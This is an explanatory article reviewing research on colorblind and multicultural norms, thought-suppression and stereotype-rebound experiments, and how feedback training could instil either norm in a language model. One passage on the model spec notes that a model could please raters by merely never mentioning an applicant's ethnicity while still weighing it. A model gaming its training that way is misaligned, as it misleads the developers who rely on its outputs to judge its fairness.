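# Colorblind and multicultural norms: what experiments on people imply for training language models

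## What do colorblind and multicultural norms ask for?

Psychologists use the term "diversity ideology" for a belief about how much differences between social groups matter and what people should do about them. Most of the research is on two such beliefs. Under the colorblind norm, people should ignore group membership when they judge or treat someone. Under the multicultural norm, they should acknowledge and value group differences. *On Melting Pots and Salad Bowls* (Leslie, Bono and colleagues, 2020), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies), uses an old metaphor for each norm. The colorblind norm is a melting pot, where ingredients blend, and the multicultural norm is a salad bowl, where they stay distinct. Most of this research concerns race and ethnicity, and a smaller share concerns gender.

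Suppose a hospital manager is hiring for a post in patient services. One applicant, Rosa Hernández, writes that she grew up in a Mexican American neighborhood and ran a Latino student association at college. A manager who follows the colorblind norm treats her role in the association as evidence that she can run an organization, just as running a chess club would be, and ignores her ethnicity. A manager who follows the multicultural norm notices and values her background, and may ask what she knows about patients from that neighborhood that the current staff don't. Neither manager may mark her down for being Mexican American, but they differ on whether to consider her ethnicity at all.

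Gündemir, Martin and Homan (2019) point out in *Understanding Diversity Ideologies From the Target's Perspective* that both norms are meant to help different groups live and work together. Supporters of colorblindness assume that sorting people into groups leads to prejudice and conflict. Their critics reply that nobody can stop sorting, since the brain registers race and sex within milliseconds, and that ignoring a minority's identity leaves the majority's ways dominant. Critics of multiculturalism fear that emphasizing differences reinforces stereotypes and divides groups.

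### Meritocracy and assimilation

Two other beliefs play down group differences, and researchers have often treated them as forms of colorblindness. Meritocracy, as Leslie and colleagues define it, means treating groups equitably and preventing discrimination. Assimilation is the belief that minorities should give up their own practices and adopt the majority's.

A meritocratic manager at the hospital holds every application to the same standard. She may know which group each applicant belongs to, and she has to know if she wants to check that the hospital hires fairly. An assimilationist manager would hire Hernández as long as Hernández fits in with the way the staff already talk and work. Colorblindness is a rule about what the manager pays attention to, meritocracy is a rule about what she does, and assimilation puts the burden of adapting on the applicant. Assimilation also ranks the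 groups, by implying that the majority's culture is better.

Questionnaires mix these ideas. In the Color-Blind Racial Attitudes Scale (CoBRAS), which Neville and colleagues published in 2000, people rate 20 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Three of the statements count toward the same total even though Leslie and colleagues classify them as expressing different ideas. "Talking about racial issues causes unnecessary tension" expresses colorblindness. The claim that anyone who works hard can become rich, whatever their race, expresses meritocracy. "Immigrants should try to fit into the culture and values of the U.S." expresses assimilation.

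EMERGE's *Color-Blind Racial Attitudes Scale (CoBRAS)*, an entry in a database of survey measures, lists ten of the scale's 20 statements as reverse-scored, including "Racism is a major problem in the U.S." Someone who strongly agrees with that statement gets a lower colorblindness score, even if she takes care never to consider race when she judges anyone. This scoring fits the scale's purpose, because Neville's Liberation Lab at the University of Illinois defines color-blind racial ideology as the denial, distortion or minimization of racism, which is a belief about society rather than a rule for treating people. The meritocracy item also measures a belief about society, since someone can think employers ought to treat groups equitably and deny that they do.

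Whether colorblindness goes with more or less prejudice may depend on which items a researcher uses to measure it. Whitley, Luttrell and Schultz (2019), in *Racial Colorblindness*, analyzed 45 colorblindness items and found three clusters. People who rejected sorting others into categories tended to be less prejudiced, people who avoided the topic of race tended to be more prejudiced, and an orientation toward equality was unrelated to prejudice. The internal structure of the CoBRAS is also uncertain. Zhao and Ajayi (2026), in *Psychometric Assessment of the Color-Blind Racial Attitudes Scale (CoBRAS)*, tested the proposed groupings of its items on 563 White college students and found inconsistent support for them. To deal with these measurement problems, Leslie and colleagues classified every measure by its content rather than its label and dropped any in which fewer than two thirds of the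 items captured a single ideology.

Organizations mix the norms as well. *Disentangling the nuances of diversity ideologies* (2024) coded the diversity statements of 100 American universities and 248 large companies. Equality appeared in 77 percent of the university statements and 54 percent of the company statements. The worth of individual differences appeared in about 70 percent of both, and the worth of group differences in 49 percent of the university statements and 22 percent of the company statements. Many statements contained several of these ideas. The paper's literature review found no paper in which the ideologies consisted of a single component, so a "colorblind" message in a laboratory study is usually a blend too.

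### Why one theory predicts both outcomes

Most of this research draws on social categorization theory. According to this theory, people sort themselves and others into groups and readily notice who belongs to which. They favor their own group and look down on others because doing so helps them think well of themselves.

Leslie and colleagues describe two opposite recommendations that researchers have drawn from this theory. If sorting people into groups causes favoritism, then making groups less salient (less prominent in a person's mind) should reduce it, which supports the colorblind norm. But the theory also holds that group membership is highly salient and matters to people's sense of who they are. If so, people cannot ignore groups and would lose something if they did, so a norm of acknowledging and respecting differences should work better.

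The disagreement depends on two factual questions. The first is whether telling people to disregard a group makes them notice it less or only makes them talk about it less. The second is whether noticing a group does harm by itself or only when people also have a low opinion of the group. The theory doesn't answer either question, so it is compatible with either norm producing better outcomes, and comparing outcomes alone can't test it. The more informative experiments also measure how the norms affect people's attention and thoughts.

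### Kinds of bias and ways to measure them

"Bias" can mean prejudice, which is negative feeling toward a group, stereotyping, which is belief about its traits, or discrimination, which is worse treatment of its members. A manager might feel uneasy around Mexican Americans, believe that they care more about family than career, or rank Hernández below an equally qualified applicant. Any of these can occur without the others. Leslie and colleagues cite meta-analyses in which the correlations among the three range from .11 to .37, so each accounts for at most about 14 percent of the variation in another. Stereotypes also need not be hostile. Calling a group "family-oriented" doesn't condemn it, and a norm that celebrates difference might well encourage such beliefs while discouraging contempt.

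Researchers measure bias explicitly by asking people about it. For example, in *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures*, Axt, Buttrick and Feng (2023) had people place themselves on a seven-point scale from a strong preference for Black people to a strong preference for White people. Respondents can easily distort such answers. With implicit measures, researchers infer the same attitudes from a task that never asks about them. In *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*, Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021) recommend using "implicit" to mean only "indirectly measured", without claiming that the attitude is unconscious.

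The Implicit Association Test, or IAT, is the best known of these tasks. In the race version, a person uses two keys to sort faces and words as fast as possible. For part of the test, White faces share a key with pleasant words and Black faces share the other with unpleasant words. Then the pairing switches. If the person sorts faster under the first arrangement, researchers infer a stronger link between "White" and "good". The score is the difference in average speed between the two arrangements, scaled by how much the person's response times vary.

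One person's score on the Implicit Association Test is imprecise. Greenwald and colleagues report that scores from two occasions correlate at only .50 on average. Cummins and Hussey found in *The individual-level precision of implicit measures* (2025) that a score at the cut-off for "moderate bias" is compatible with anything from no bias to strong bias. The link between scores and behavior is also uncertain. Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues found in *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (2018) that the correlation ranged from .02 to .37, depending on a study's methods. Schimmack argues in *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests* (2021) that the test captures nothing beyond what self-report does.

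Evidence on the norms relies heavily on direct questions. In the data Leslie and colleagues pooled, every measure of stereotyping and discrimination was explicit, as were 99 percent of the measures of prejudice.

### How a language model could learn either norm

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes how likely each possible next token is, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Developers train it on a very large body of writing. At each point in that writing, the program predicts the next token, and training adjusts the program's internal numbers to make the token that actually followed more probable. The result, called the base model, continues a text in whatever way the text suggests. Because people wrote the training text, the patterns the model learns include what people habitually write about immigrants, nurses or Muslims.

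Developers next fine-tune the model on requests paired with good answers, so that it answers a question where the base model might have listed more questions. In feedback training, the stage after that, the model produces several answers to a request, and people, or another model applying written principles, judge which is better. Training then makes the preferred kind of answer more likely, usually by using a learned score that estimates what the judges would prefer.

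Suppose a user pastes in the hospital applications and asks whom to interview. One answer compares the candidates' experience and leaves out Hernández's background. Another also says that her knowledge of a community the hospital serves counts in her favor. Raters told to prefer answers that leave ethnicity aside would choose the first, while raters told to prefer answers that recognize and respect an applicant's culture would choose the second. Training on many thousands of such comparisons could turn the same base model into either kind of assistant. The model would be trained only on the raters' choices, not on the text of the guideline.

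Developers write documents for this purpose. OpenAI's *Large Language Model Spec* (2024) was the first draft of its public account of how its models should behave. In it, the company said it meant the text to guide researchers and data labelers who create data for feedback training, and that it was working on ways for models to learn from the text directly. Askell and Carlsmith wrote much of *Claude's constitution*, the corresponding document for Anthropic's models.

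OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) has passages close to both norms. Under the heading "Uphold fairness", it says the assistant should attend to relevant context and ignore irrelevant details. In its example, a user submits the same proof of the Pythagorean theorem twice, once under the name Mike and once under Maria. Both must get a 5, and giving Maria a 4.5 is a violation. The example fits meritocracy and colorblindness equally well, because a grader could pass either by never looking at the names or by noticing them and applying the same standard anyway. The same section also warns against shying away from differences, and counts refusing to give average SAT scores by ethnicity as a failure. That rules out one colorblind habit, silence about race, but doesn't require anyone to value the differences.

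OpenAI comes closest to the multicultural norm in a passage on the jirga, a council of elders in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. The approved answer explains why communities value the jirga and also reports criticism of some of its rulings. The rejected answer says that modern courts should probably replace it, which is a small example of assimilation. The fairness rule has the highest level of authority, so neither users nor the businesses that build on the model can override it, but they can change the default that the jirga example illustrates.

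Written principles of this kind are definite enough for a model to apply roughly as people would. When OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking rank answers according to the Model Spec, its rankings agreed with people's about 80 percent of the time, and agreement was high on fairness. But being able to judge answers by a principle is different from learning to follow it in training. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, partly because a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. The hiring example has this weakness because raters who reward the answer without ethnicity see only the text. A model could satisfy them by giving a candidate's ethnicity no weight or merely by never mentioning it.

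People can also follow a colorblind rule in those two ways, but they already have group loyalties and often want to avoid looking prejudiced, whereas a model has been shaped by its training text and the answers it was rewarded for. So what effects do the two norms have on people, and which of those effects could a trained model share?

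## Does trying not to stereotype make people stereotype more?

The most direct way to ignore someone's group is to try not to think about it. Psychologists call this suppression, and the best-known experiment on it used a harmless thought. Wegner, Schneider and colleagues (1987), in *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression*, asked 34 students to sit alone with a tape recorder and say aloud whatever came to mind. Half the students spent five minutes trying not to think of a white bear, ringing a bell whenever they thought of one, and then five minutes trying to think of one. The other half did the tasks in the opposite order.

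While suppressing the thought, students still rang the bell or mentioned the bear six or seven times in five minutes. When they were then asked to think about the bear, they showed a rebound effect, reporting the thought about 22 times, compared with about 16 times for students who had started by thinking about it. Their bell rings also became more frequent over the five minutes, whereas bell rings tailed off in every other period.

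The recordings also hint at how people suppress a thought. Soon after hearing the instruction, many students said something like "Okay, so I'll think of something else". The thought of the bear usually returned when they had finished a sentence and fallen silent.

### Why suppression might strengthen a thought

In 1994 Wegner proposed an explanation called ironic process theory, in which suppressing a thought involves two mental processes. One is a deliberate search for something else to think about, which takes effort and attention. The other is a monitor that checks for the unwanted thought, so that the person can look for a new distraction if it appears. The monitor runs automatically and needs little attention. But checking for a thought requires keeping it ready in some form, which makes it more accessible, meaning it comes to mind more easily.

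Suppose the hospital manager tries not to think about Rosa Hernández's ethnicity while reading her application. Suppression mostly succeeds while the manager can concentrate on Hernández's work experience. If she then has to remember a phone number, she has less attention for the search for other thoughts, but the monitor keeps checking for the unwanted one. The thought of ethnicity is now unusually accessible and no other thought is crowding it out, so she may think about it more than if she had never tried to avoid it. This effect is called immediate enhancement, and the theory predicts it only under mental load, such as a second task or time pressure.

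Rebound doesn't require cognitive load. When the manager puts the application down, she stops searching for distractions, but the repeated checking has left the thought accessible, and it can affect how she reads the next application. *The Roles of Motivation and Ability* (Wyer, Sherman and Stroessner, 2000) also describes an older explanation from Wegner's work, in which distractions become reminders. Someone who looks at a computer to avoid thinking of a white bear may think of the bear when she next sees the computer. If reminders cause rebound, it should weaken when people move to a different room, whereas rebound caused by greater accessibility should persist.

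### The skinhead experiments

Macrae, Bodenhausen and colleagues (1994), in *Out of mind but back in sight*, tested whether a suppressed stereotype of skinheads would rebound, as thoughts of a white bear had. According to a review by Monteith, Sherman and Devine (1998), *Suppression as a Stereotype Control Strategy*, all three experiments began with people seeing a photograph of a skinhead and writing about a typical day in his life. The experimenters told half of them to avoid stereotypes and gave the others no such instruction. Those told to avoid stereotypes wrote less stereotypical essays, so suppression worked while they were writing.

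The experimenters then measured what happened once people had stopped trying:

- **Essays.** Everyone wrote about a second skinhead, this time without any instruction about stereotypes. The people who had suppressed the stereotype earlier now wrote the more stereotypical essays.
- **Choice of seat.** People expected to meet the skinhead from the photograph. He had apparently left the room, with his belongings on a chair. Suppressors sat farther from that chair than the others did.
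- **Word recognition.** People decided as fast as they could whether strings of letters were words. Suppressors responded faster to words that fit the skinhead stereotype, which suggests that it had become more accessible.

People can also start suppressing stereotypes without being told to. A reminder of a social norm was apparently enough in an experiment by Wyer, Sherman and Stroessner that Monteith and colleagues describe. Some people answered questions about African Americans after learning that a student group concerned with racial equality was running the study. They then read about a man called Donald, whose race was not mentioned and whose behavior was ambiguous. They judged him more aggressive than a control group did, as did people who had been explicitly told to suppress stereotypes.

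Macrae and other colleagues found a related effect on memory. People listened to an elderly person's self-description, which contained 12 stereotypical details, such as playing bingo once a week, and 18 others. A week later, those who had tried to suppress stereotypes while listening remembered more of the stereotypical details and fewer of the others. For someone assessing job applicants, this could matter more than a passing stereotypical thought, because she may forget the details that distinguish an applicant from the stereotype.

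Monteith and colleagues doubt that the essay experiments demonstrate Wegner's automatic monitor. A person avoiding thoughts of a white bear can think about anything else, but a person writing about a skinhead has to stay on the subject. She may be controlling what she writes more than what she thinks, deliberately calling the stereotype to mind and comparing each sentence with it. This conscious rehearsal could make the stereotype more accessible without an automatic monitor.

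### Trying to avoid race under time pressure

An instruction to ignore race has to mention race, and that mention may bring stereotypes to mind. In *Best laid plans*, Payne, Lambert and Jacoby (2002) tested this by comparing people who tried to avoid using race with people who tried to use it. The 97 participants were students, none of them Black. On each trial, a Black or White face appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by a gun or a hand tool for a tenth of a second. The student then had to press a key to identify the object, within a time limit that grew shorter during the experiment.

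Students in the control group heard nothing about race. The experimenters told everyone else that people sometimes identify guns faster and more accurately after seeing a Black face. They then asked one group to respond as a completely unbiased person would, and another to play a racial profiler and use the faces as a clue.

Payne and colleagues compared errors that fit the stereotype with errors that went against it. Calling a tool a gun fits the stereotype after a Black face, and calling a gun a tool fits it after a White face. Stereotypical errors were more common than the other kind by 1.5 percentage points in the control group, 2.7 points in the group avoiding race and 4.5 points in the group using it. The instruction to avoid race did not reduce the bias, but the avoiding group did not differ significantly from the controls either. Payne and colleagues conclude that the instruction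 increased the bias, but they found a significant increase only by pooling the avoiding group with the group that was trying to use race.

They also used a method called process dissociation to work out how race affected the answers. It assumes that a student identifies the object correctly from its appearance with probability *D*. When that fails, she falls back on a guess, and *A* is the probability that the guess is "gun". After a Black face, this gives:

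- probability of answering "gun" to a gun = *D* + (1 − *D*)*A*
- probability of answering "gun" to a tool = (1 − *D*)*A*

*D* equals the rate of correctly identified guns minus the error rate on tools, and *A* equals that error rate divided by 1 − *D*. At the shortest time limit, for example, students who were avoiding race correctly identified 82 percent of guns after a Black face and mistook 22 percent of tools for guns. From these group averages, *D* is .82 − .22 = .60, and *A* is .22/.40 = .55. After a White face, *D* is also .60, but *A* is about .48. The students could tell guns from tools equally well after either face, and race affected only their guesses.

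Shorter time limits reduced *D*, so students guessed more often and race had more chances to affect the answer, but the effect of race on each guess stayed about the same. Trying to be unbiased neither raised *D* nor reduced the effect of race on guesses. That effect was somewhat larger in the two groups that had heard about race than in the control group. Payne and colleagues report this difference as significant, although their test statistic (*F* = 3.81) falls just short of the usual threshold.

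The racial profilers had the largest bias even though they weren't suppressing anything, so the experiment is better evidence that drawing attention to race can backfire than that suppressing stereotypes backfires. It also shows that a sincere instruction to be fair may do little when people have less than a second to respond.

### Who rebounds, and toward whom

Skinheads are an unusual group to study because most people see nothing wrong with stereotyping them, so Macrae's participants had little reason to keep avoiding it once the experimenter's instruction no longer applied. Monteith and colleagues argue that race, gender and sexual orientation are different, because many people object to stereotyping on these grounds and others know that it is frowned upon.

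Some researchers expect prior prejudice to matter most in whether suppressing stereotypes backfires. Monteith, Spicer and Tooman had people write about a gay couple and then, in what looked like a separate study, memorize lists of words. Among people prejudiced against gay men, those who had suppressed stereotypes while writing remembered more words that fit the stereotype, such as "artistic" and "immoral", than those who had not. People low in prejudice did not show this effect. In a companion experiment, participants wrote a second essay about another gay couple, and even the prejudiced people who had suppressed stereotypes in the first essay did not stereotype more in the second. Suppression had apparently made the stereotype come to mind more easily for them, but they still kept it out of their writing.

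Practice may explain part of the difference between people. In research by Kelly and Kahn, people who suppressed thoughts of a white bear had more of those thoughts afterward, but suppressing their own recurring unwanted thoughts caused no such rebound, probably because they had already learned which distractions worked. Someone who has tried for years to avoid stereotyping may likewise have other thoughts ready and need less effort to turn to them.

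People's motives for avoiding stereotypes affect how much practice they get at it, and what kind. People who personally reject stereotyping have a reason to avoid it even when nobody is watching. Those who mainly fear disapproval only have to avoid saying the wrong thing, so they may get good at controlling their words but have little practice controlling their thoughts. Monteith and colleagues infer much of this from research on related topics, and they note an exception for people who sincerely reject prejudice but still react negatively to Black faces without meaning to. These people have to suppress stereotypes often and often fail, and the resulting anxiety could make the next attempt harder.

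Wyer and colleagues tested motive and mental load directly, using racial stereotypes. In their first experiment, 124 students wrote about an African American or Asian American man, with or without an instruction to avoid stereotypes. They then read a story about a man called Robert, whose behavior was equally consistent with stereotypes of either group, and rated him. When the story left out Robert's race, students who had been told to avoid stereotypes rated him more stereotypically than the other students did, by 5.17 to 4.65 on a nine-point scale. When he belonged to the same group as the first man, the ratings were almost equal, at 5.07 and 4.99. That fits the idea that naming a race makes people more careful not to stereotype, but the support is weak because the effect of the instruction did not differ significantly between the two versions of the story.

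In the second experiment, with 162 students, Robert always belonged to the same group as the first man. Half the students had to remember an eight-digit number while they read about him. Wyer and colleagues found that suppression led to more stereotypical ratings only among these students, and this time the statistical test supported the difference. The load came after suppression had ended, so this is rebound that people could control when they weren't distracted. A manager who reads applications between phone calls is distracted in a similar way.

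Several later results fit ironic process theory poorly. Under that theory, a monitor that checks for one particular thought should make only that thought more accessible. But in the first three of five experiments in *When Suppressing One Stereotype Leads to Rebound of Another* (Geeraert, 2013), people who had suppressed one stereotype later wrote more stereotypical essays about members of both the same group and different groups. In the fourth, suppression made it easier to recognize words consistent with a stereotype. Geeraert argues that the habit of stereotyping rebounds, whoever the target is. If he is right, asking people to suppress stereotypes of one minority could affect how they treat other groups that nobody mentioned.

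Rebound doesn't always involve hostility. In *When Not Thinking Leads to Being and Doing*, Wyer, Mazzoni and colleagues (2010) asked people to describe inventors or mathematicians, and told some of them to avoid stereotypes. People who had suppressed the inventor stereotype then associated themselves more strongly with creativity on an implicit test, and in a second experiment they thought of more uses for household objects. Those who had suppressed the mathematician stereotype did better on logic problems. Each experiment had only about 20 people per condition, so the results need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

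Kennedy (2009), in *Suppressing Stereotypes of the Poor*, found the opposite seating result. In an experiment for her doctoral thesis, people who had suppressed stereotypes of poor Africans sat closer to an African student's chair than controls did. Kennedy suggests that this stereotype includes sympathetic elements, and that these rebounded too. That is possible, but the experiment had only 24 participants. If sitting closer and sitting farther away both count as rebound, a seating experiment can hardly provide evidence against rebound unless researchers predict the direction beforehand.

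### How strong is the evidence?

The most useful overall test is *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression* (Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2020), a meta-analysis of 31 studies published or completed between 1987 and 2015. Each study compared people suppressing a thought with other people, or the same people at another time, deliberately concentrating on it. The effect size, *d*, is the difference between the two conditions in standard deviations. A positive value means that suppression was associated with more of the unwanted thought.

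| When researchers measured the thought | Comparisons | *d* | 95% interval | *d* after bias correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During suppression, no load | 35 | −1.38 | −1.84 to −0.93 | −0.53 |
| During suppression, under load | 7 | 0.34 | 0.07 to 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Afterwards, no load during suppression | 38 | 0.19 | 0.02 to 0.36 | −0.08 |
| Afterwards, load during suppression | 3 | 0.08 | −0.75 to 0.90 | 1.92 |

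People who could give their full attention to suppressing a thought had it much less often than people who were concentrating on it. This comparison makes suppression look more effective than a comparison with people left alone would, because concentrating on a thought makes it more frequent. Two earlier meta-analyses had also found no increase in the thought during suppression, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to those analyses not examining studies with mental load separately.

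Under cognitive load the difference reversed, as Wegner predicted, but the seven comparisons come from only four papers and 355 people. Some of the reversal may come from the comparison group, because load also disrupts people who are trying to concentrate on a thought, so they have it less. The suppressors may therefore not have had the thought more often than if they had been left alone. The type of measure may also matter, since all five comparisons that used indirect measures found enhancement, while the two in which people reported their own thoughts found none.

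The evidence for rebound is weaker. Across all 41 comparisons, the effect was small (0.19). Wang and colleagues conclude that rebound occurs with or without load. But only three comparisons, with 81 people in total, involved load, and the results of those three are compatible with a large effect in either direction.

Publication bias is a more serious problem. Journals are more likely to publish a small study if it finds a striking result, so the published average can be too high. Wang and colleagues estimated the effect without this bias by looking at how the studies' results varied with their precision. The overall rebound effect fell from 0.19 to −0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero. They caution that such corrections are unreliable when studies disagree as much as these do, and the correction did produce an implausible value of 1.92 for three small comparisons. Still, the rebound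 effect is a poor basis for policy if a standard correction removes it.

Wang and colleagues left eight eligible studies out of their analysis because they could not obtain the data they needed. One is a 1995 dissertation on suppressing racist thoughts, and another is *Nonreplicating white bears and other irrepressible cautions* (1998).

The meta-analysis has almost no data on stereotypes. Most of its studies are about worries, painful memories, pain, former partners or white bears. Only one, by Galinsky and Moskowitz, is about stereotypes, and it contributes a single comparison, with 18 people and a very large rebound effect of 1.17. The meta-analysis excludes the skinhead experiments because their control groups wrote freely and did not have to concentrate on the stereotype. We therefore can't treat the figure of 0.19 as the size of stereotype rebound, or the corrected figure as proof that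 it doesn't exist.

Judgments about stereotypes therefore depend on individual experiments, whose results differ in a fairly consistent way. Rebound appears most clearly when people feel free to stereotype the group, when the second person's race is unstated, or when people are too busy to correct themselves. It tends to be absent when people have a reason to be careful and enough attention to do so. This pattern makes sense, but researchers found much of it by dividing modest samples into small groups, which can also produce patterns by chance. Wang and colleagues call for large preregistered replications, in which researchers commit to their predictions and analysis before collecting data.

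A workplace norm also applies for years, whereas in most of the pooled studies people suppressed a thought for about five minutes. Wang and colleagues found it unclear whether rebound lasts beyond the first ten minutes after suppression. Wegner speculated that the search for distractions might become automatic with repetition, which would make long-term suppression less fragile than suppression in the laboratory.

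### Alternatives to suppression

If the trouble with suppression is that people have to keep checking for a thought, giving them something else to think about should help. In the follow-up to the white bear experiment, experimenters told people to think of a red Volkswagen whenever the bear came to mind. According to Scientific American's *Of polar bears and consciousness*, this made little difference while people were suppressing the thought but reduced the later rebound.

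People can replace a stereotype with the opposite expectation. Monteith and colleagues describe experiments by Blair and Banaji in which people sorted male and female first names. Participants were normally faster when a name followed a word that fit the gender stereotype, such as "nurse" before "Jane". Blair and Banaji told some participants to expect the opposite pairing. With two seconds between word and name, these participants were faster when the pairing went against the stereotype. Even with about a third of a second or less, too little time for deliberate correction, the instruction weakened the usual advantage.

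People can also pursue fairness as a positive goal. In Wegner's theory, someone trying to think in an egalitarian way monitors for anything unrelated to that goal. That covers far more than one stereotype, so the monitoring shouldn't keep the stereotype especially accessible. Or people can look closely at the individual. Sherman, Stroessner and Azam found that people low in prejudice based their impressions of a gay man on the details they had noticed and remembered about him, while prejudiced people's judgments were unrelated to those details. Before deciding whom to interview, the hospital manager could write down what each applicant achieved in her last job.

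If-then plans, which psychologists call implementation intentions, tie a response to a specific cue. In the weapon task that Payne and colleagues used, people who planned to think "safe" whenever they saw a Black face were less influenced by the stereotype than a control group. In a similar task, where players decide whether to shoot a man who may be armed, a plan to ignore race also reduced racial bias. Payne's students had failed at that same goal. The difference suggests that a colorblind goal need not backfire if people decide in advance exactly when and how they will act on it.

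## Which norm leaves people less prejudiced?

In surveys, people who endorse the multicultural norm tend to report less prejudice than people who don't, while people who endorse the colorblind norm report about as much as those who reject it. In experiments where researchers persuade people of one norm and then measure their bias, either norm can reduce it. The evidence that one works better comes from small studies whose materials differed in more than the norm.

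Researchers in these experiments try to convince people of a principle, rather than telling them what not to think, as in the suppression experiments. They usually use texts from *Framing Interethnic Ideology* (Wolsko, Park and colleagues, 2000). Participants read that social scientists agree on how to improve relations between ethnic groups. The colorblind version advises them to judge others as individuals and look beyond skin color, while the multicultural version advises them to understand and value the experiences of different groups. Participants then list three ways this approach could benefit their country and, from a list of reasons that other people supposedly gave, pick the ones closest to their own. Finally, they answer questions about ethnic groups or take an indirect test.

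### What the messages change

In the first of three experiments, Wolsko and colleagues randomly assigned 117 White students at the University of Colorado to read the colorblind text (38 students), the multicultural text (42), or neither (37). The researchers told this last group, the control, only that they were interested in perceptions of Black and White Americans. All the students then estimated what percentage of Black and of White Americans had various traits, and rated on a "feeling thermometer" how warmly they felt toward each racial group. The researchers expected both texts to weaken the students' preference for their own racial group, and the multicultural text to strengthen stereotypes as well.

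Students showed about the same level of prejudice after reading either text, although the multicultural text sometimes led to more positive views of the other group. The texts differed more clearly in their effect on stereotyping. Students who read the multicultural text saw larger differences between the groups than those who read the colorblind text, both in traits that flattered their own group and in traits that flattered the other. Their stereotypes were also more accurate, and they relied more on ethnicity when judging individuals. A hospital manager who had just read the multicultural text might assume from Rosa Hernández's ethnicity that she puts family first, and like her for it. By the definitions used here, the manager would be stereotyping her without being prejudiced against her.

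A much-cited experiment by Richeson and Nussbaum (2004) favored the multicultural norm more clearly. They gave White American students slightly shortened versions of the two texts, then measured racial attitudes with direct questions and a reaction-time task. Students who read the colorblind text showed more bias on both measures than those who read the multicultural text. But the experiment had no control group, so nobody can tell whether the colorblind text increased bias, the multicultural text reduced it, or both. The result therefore doesn't show whether a colorblind norm is better or worse than no norm at all.

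### When the groups are in conflict

The students in these experiments had nothing at stake. Correll, Park and Allegra Smith (2008), in *Colorblind and Multicultural Prejudice Reduction Strategies in High-Conflict Situations*, asked whether the messages still work when another group's gain is the reader's loss. They argue that conflict is especially hard to reconcile with colorblindness. If a person gets along with another group because she believes that the groups don't differ, a clash of interests is a difference she can't easily ignore, and she can either give up the belief or deny the conflict. Someone who expects groups to differ can treat the clash as one unpleasant difference among many pleasant ones. But she might also decide that the clash reflects what the other group is like, and become more hostile.

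The first study again used 117 White students at the University of Colorado, but this time the control group listed their thoughts about ethnic relations for a comparable time. After reading a text or listing their thoughts, the students read a fake newspaper article about a Hispanic student association that wanted minority students to get priority registration for popular classes. In the low-conflict version, the university would enlarge the classes, so White students would lose nothing. In the high-conflict version, minority students would register early and take places that White students wanted.

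The students then rated how warmly they felt toward several groups and described Hispanics and Whites on pairs of scales. One scale ran from "passive" to "assertive" and another from "pushy" to "cooperative". Both measure how forceful a group seems, but "assertive" implies approval and "pushy" implies disapproval. Researchers can compare the two ratings to separate how a student describes a group from how much she approves of it.

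Both texts reduced prejudice compared with the control group when conflict was low, but only the colorblind text did when conflict was high. Correll and colleagues then tested whether the students were hiding their reactions. In a second study, they added implicit measures, and on these the colorblind group was as biased as the multicultural group. In a third, they measured prejudice after a delay, and the colorblind group was more prejudiced than the multicultural group. A fourth study gave similar results when the researchers measured which norm students already believed in instead of trying to persuade them of one. Correll and colleagues conclude that the colorblind students had suppressed their reaction to the conflict and that the reaction later rebounded.

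That explanation fits the findings on suppression, but the evidence for it is limited. The first study split 117 students among six conditions, or about 20 in each. The journalist Jesse Singal points out another problem in *Adam Grant vs. Coleman Hughes, Part 2* (2024), an essay on a dispute over this research. The researchers had expected the high-conflict article to make students more prejudiced, and it didn't. They inferred that the students resented the proposal and hid their resentment, which is possible, but the article may also have failed to provoke them. Rebound in the strict sense means more prejudice than among people who never suppressed anything. A gap between the colorblind and multicultural groups after a delay doesn't establish that, because the multicultural text may simply have had a longer-lasting benefit.

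### Do the messages change what people notice?

If colorblindness works as social categorization theory suggests, people who read the colorblind text should sort others into groups less. Until recently, researchers had tested this only by asking participants directly, and participants who have just argued for colorblindness know which answer is expected.

*Reconsidering Categorization-Related Inferences from Multicultural and Colorblind Prejudice Reduction Interventions* (Becker, Teige-Mocigemba and colleagues, 2025) used a memory test instead. The 318 participants, most of them students in Germany, read a German version of one of the two texts or one of two control texts. They then saw photographs of six German and six Turkish men, each paired with four behaviors, such as often joking at other people's expense. In a surprise test, they had to pick out the behaviors they had seen and say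 which man had done each.

People make many mistakes in this task. A participant might often attribute one Turkish man's behavior to another Turkish man but seldom to a German. She has remembered the man's ethnicity but forgotten which man he was, so she must have sorted the men by ethnicity when she first saw them. Becker and colleagues used a statistical model to separate memory for ethnicity from guessing.

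Participants who read the colorblind text sorted the men by ethnicity as much as those who read the multicultural text. The data were 4.7 times as likely if the two texts had the same effect on sorting as if their effects differed slightly, which is moderate evidence that they don't differ. One of the control texts reduced sorting, though the reduction was clear in only one of the two versions of the experiment. That text didn't mention ethnic groups and told participants that they could learn a lot about people from how they behave. This result fits the advice to concentrate on what each applicant has done.

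This experiment directly tests whether telling people to disregard a group makes them notice it less. The most widely used colorblind text does not seem to have that effect. One likely reason is that it keeps mentioning the ethnic groups readers are supposed to disregard. The experiment used only one kind of memory test and German students, although Becker and colleagues know of no reason to think Americans would respond differently.

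The texts also differ in how positive they are, which has nothing to do with sorting. Early in the colorblind text, readers learn that the country is experiencing "a great deal of conflict among various ethnic groups". Readers of the multicultural text learn that different groups could be a great asset, bringing new ways of solving problems as well as food, music and art. Becker and colleagues asked 80 people how positively each text portrayed people of different ethnic backgrounds living together. The multicultural text scored 5.95 on a seven-point scale and the colorblind text 4.05, although Wolsko and colleagues had considered the two equally positive. The difference is 1.34 standard deviations, which is very large for psychology, and a second sample also rated the multicultural text as clearly more positive.

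So people may express less prejudice after reading the multicultural text for reasons other than the norm. They may feel warmer toward immigrants because they have just read something cheerful about them, or they may be saying what they think the researchers hope to hear. *Multiculturalism, Culture Mixing, and Prejudice* (2021), an experiment on Hong Kong students, also suggests that feelings matter. Compared with a control text, a multicultural text made students prouder, and greater pride went with better attitudes toward other groups. A text advocating assimilation worsened those attitudes by making students angrier.

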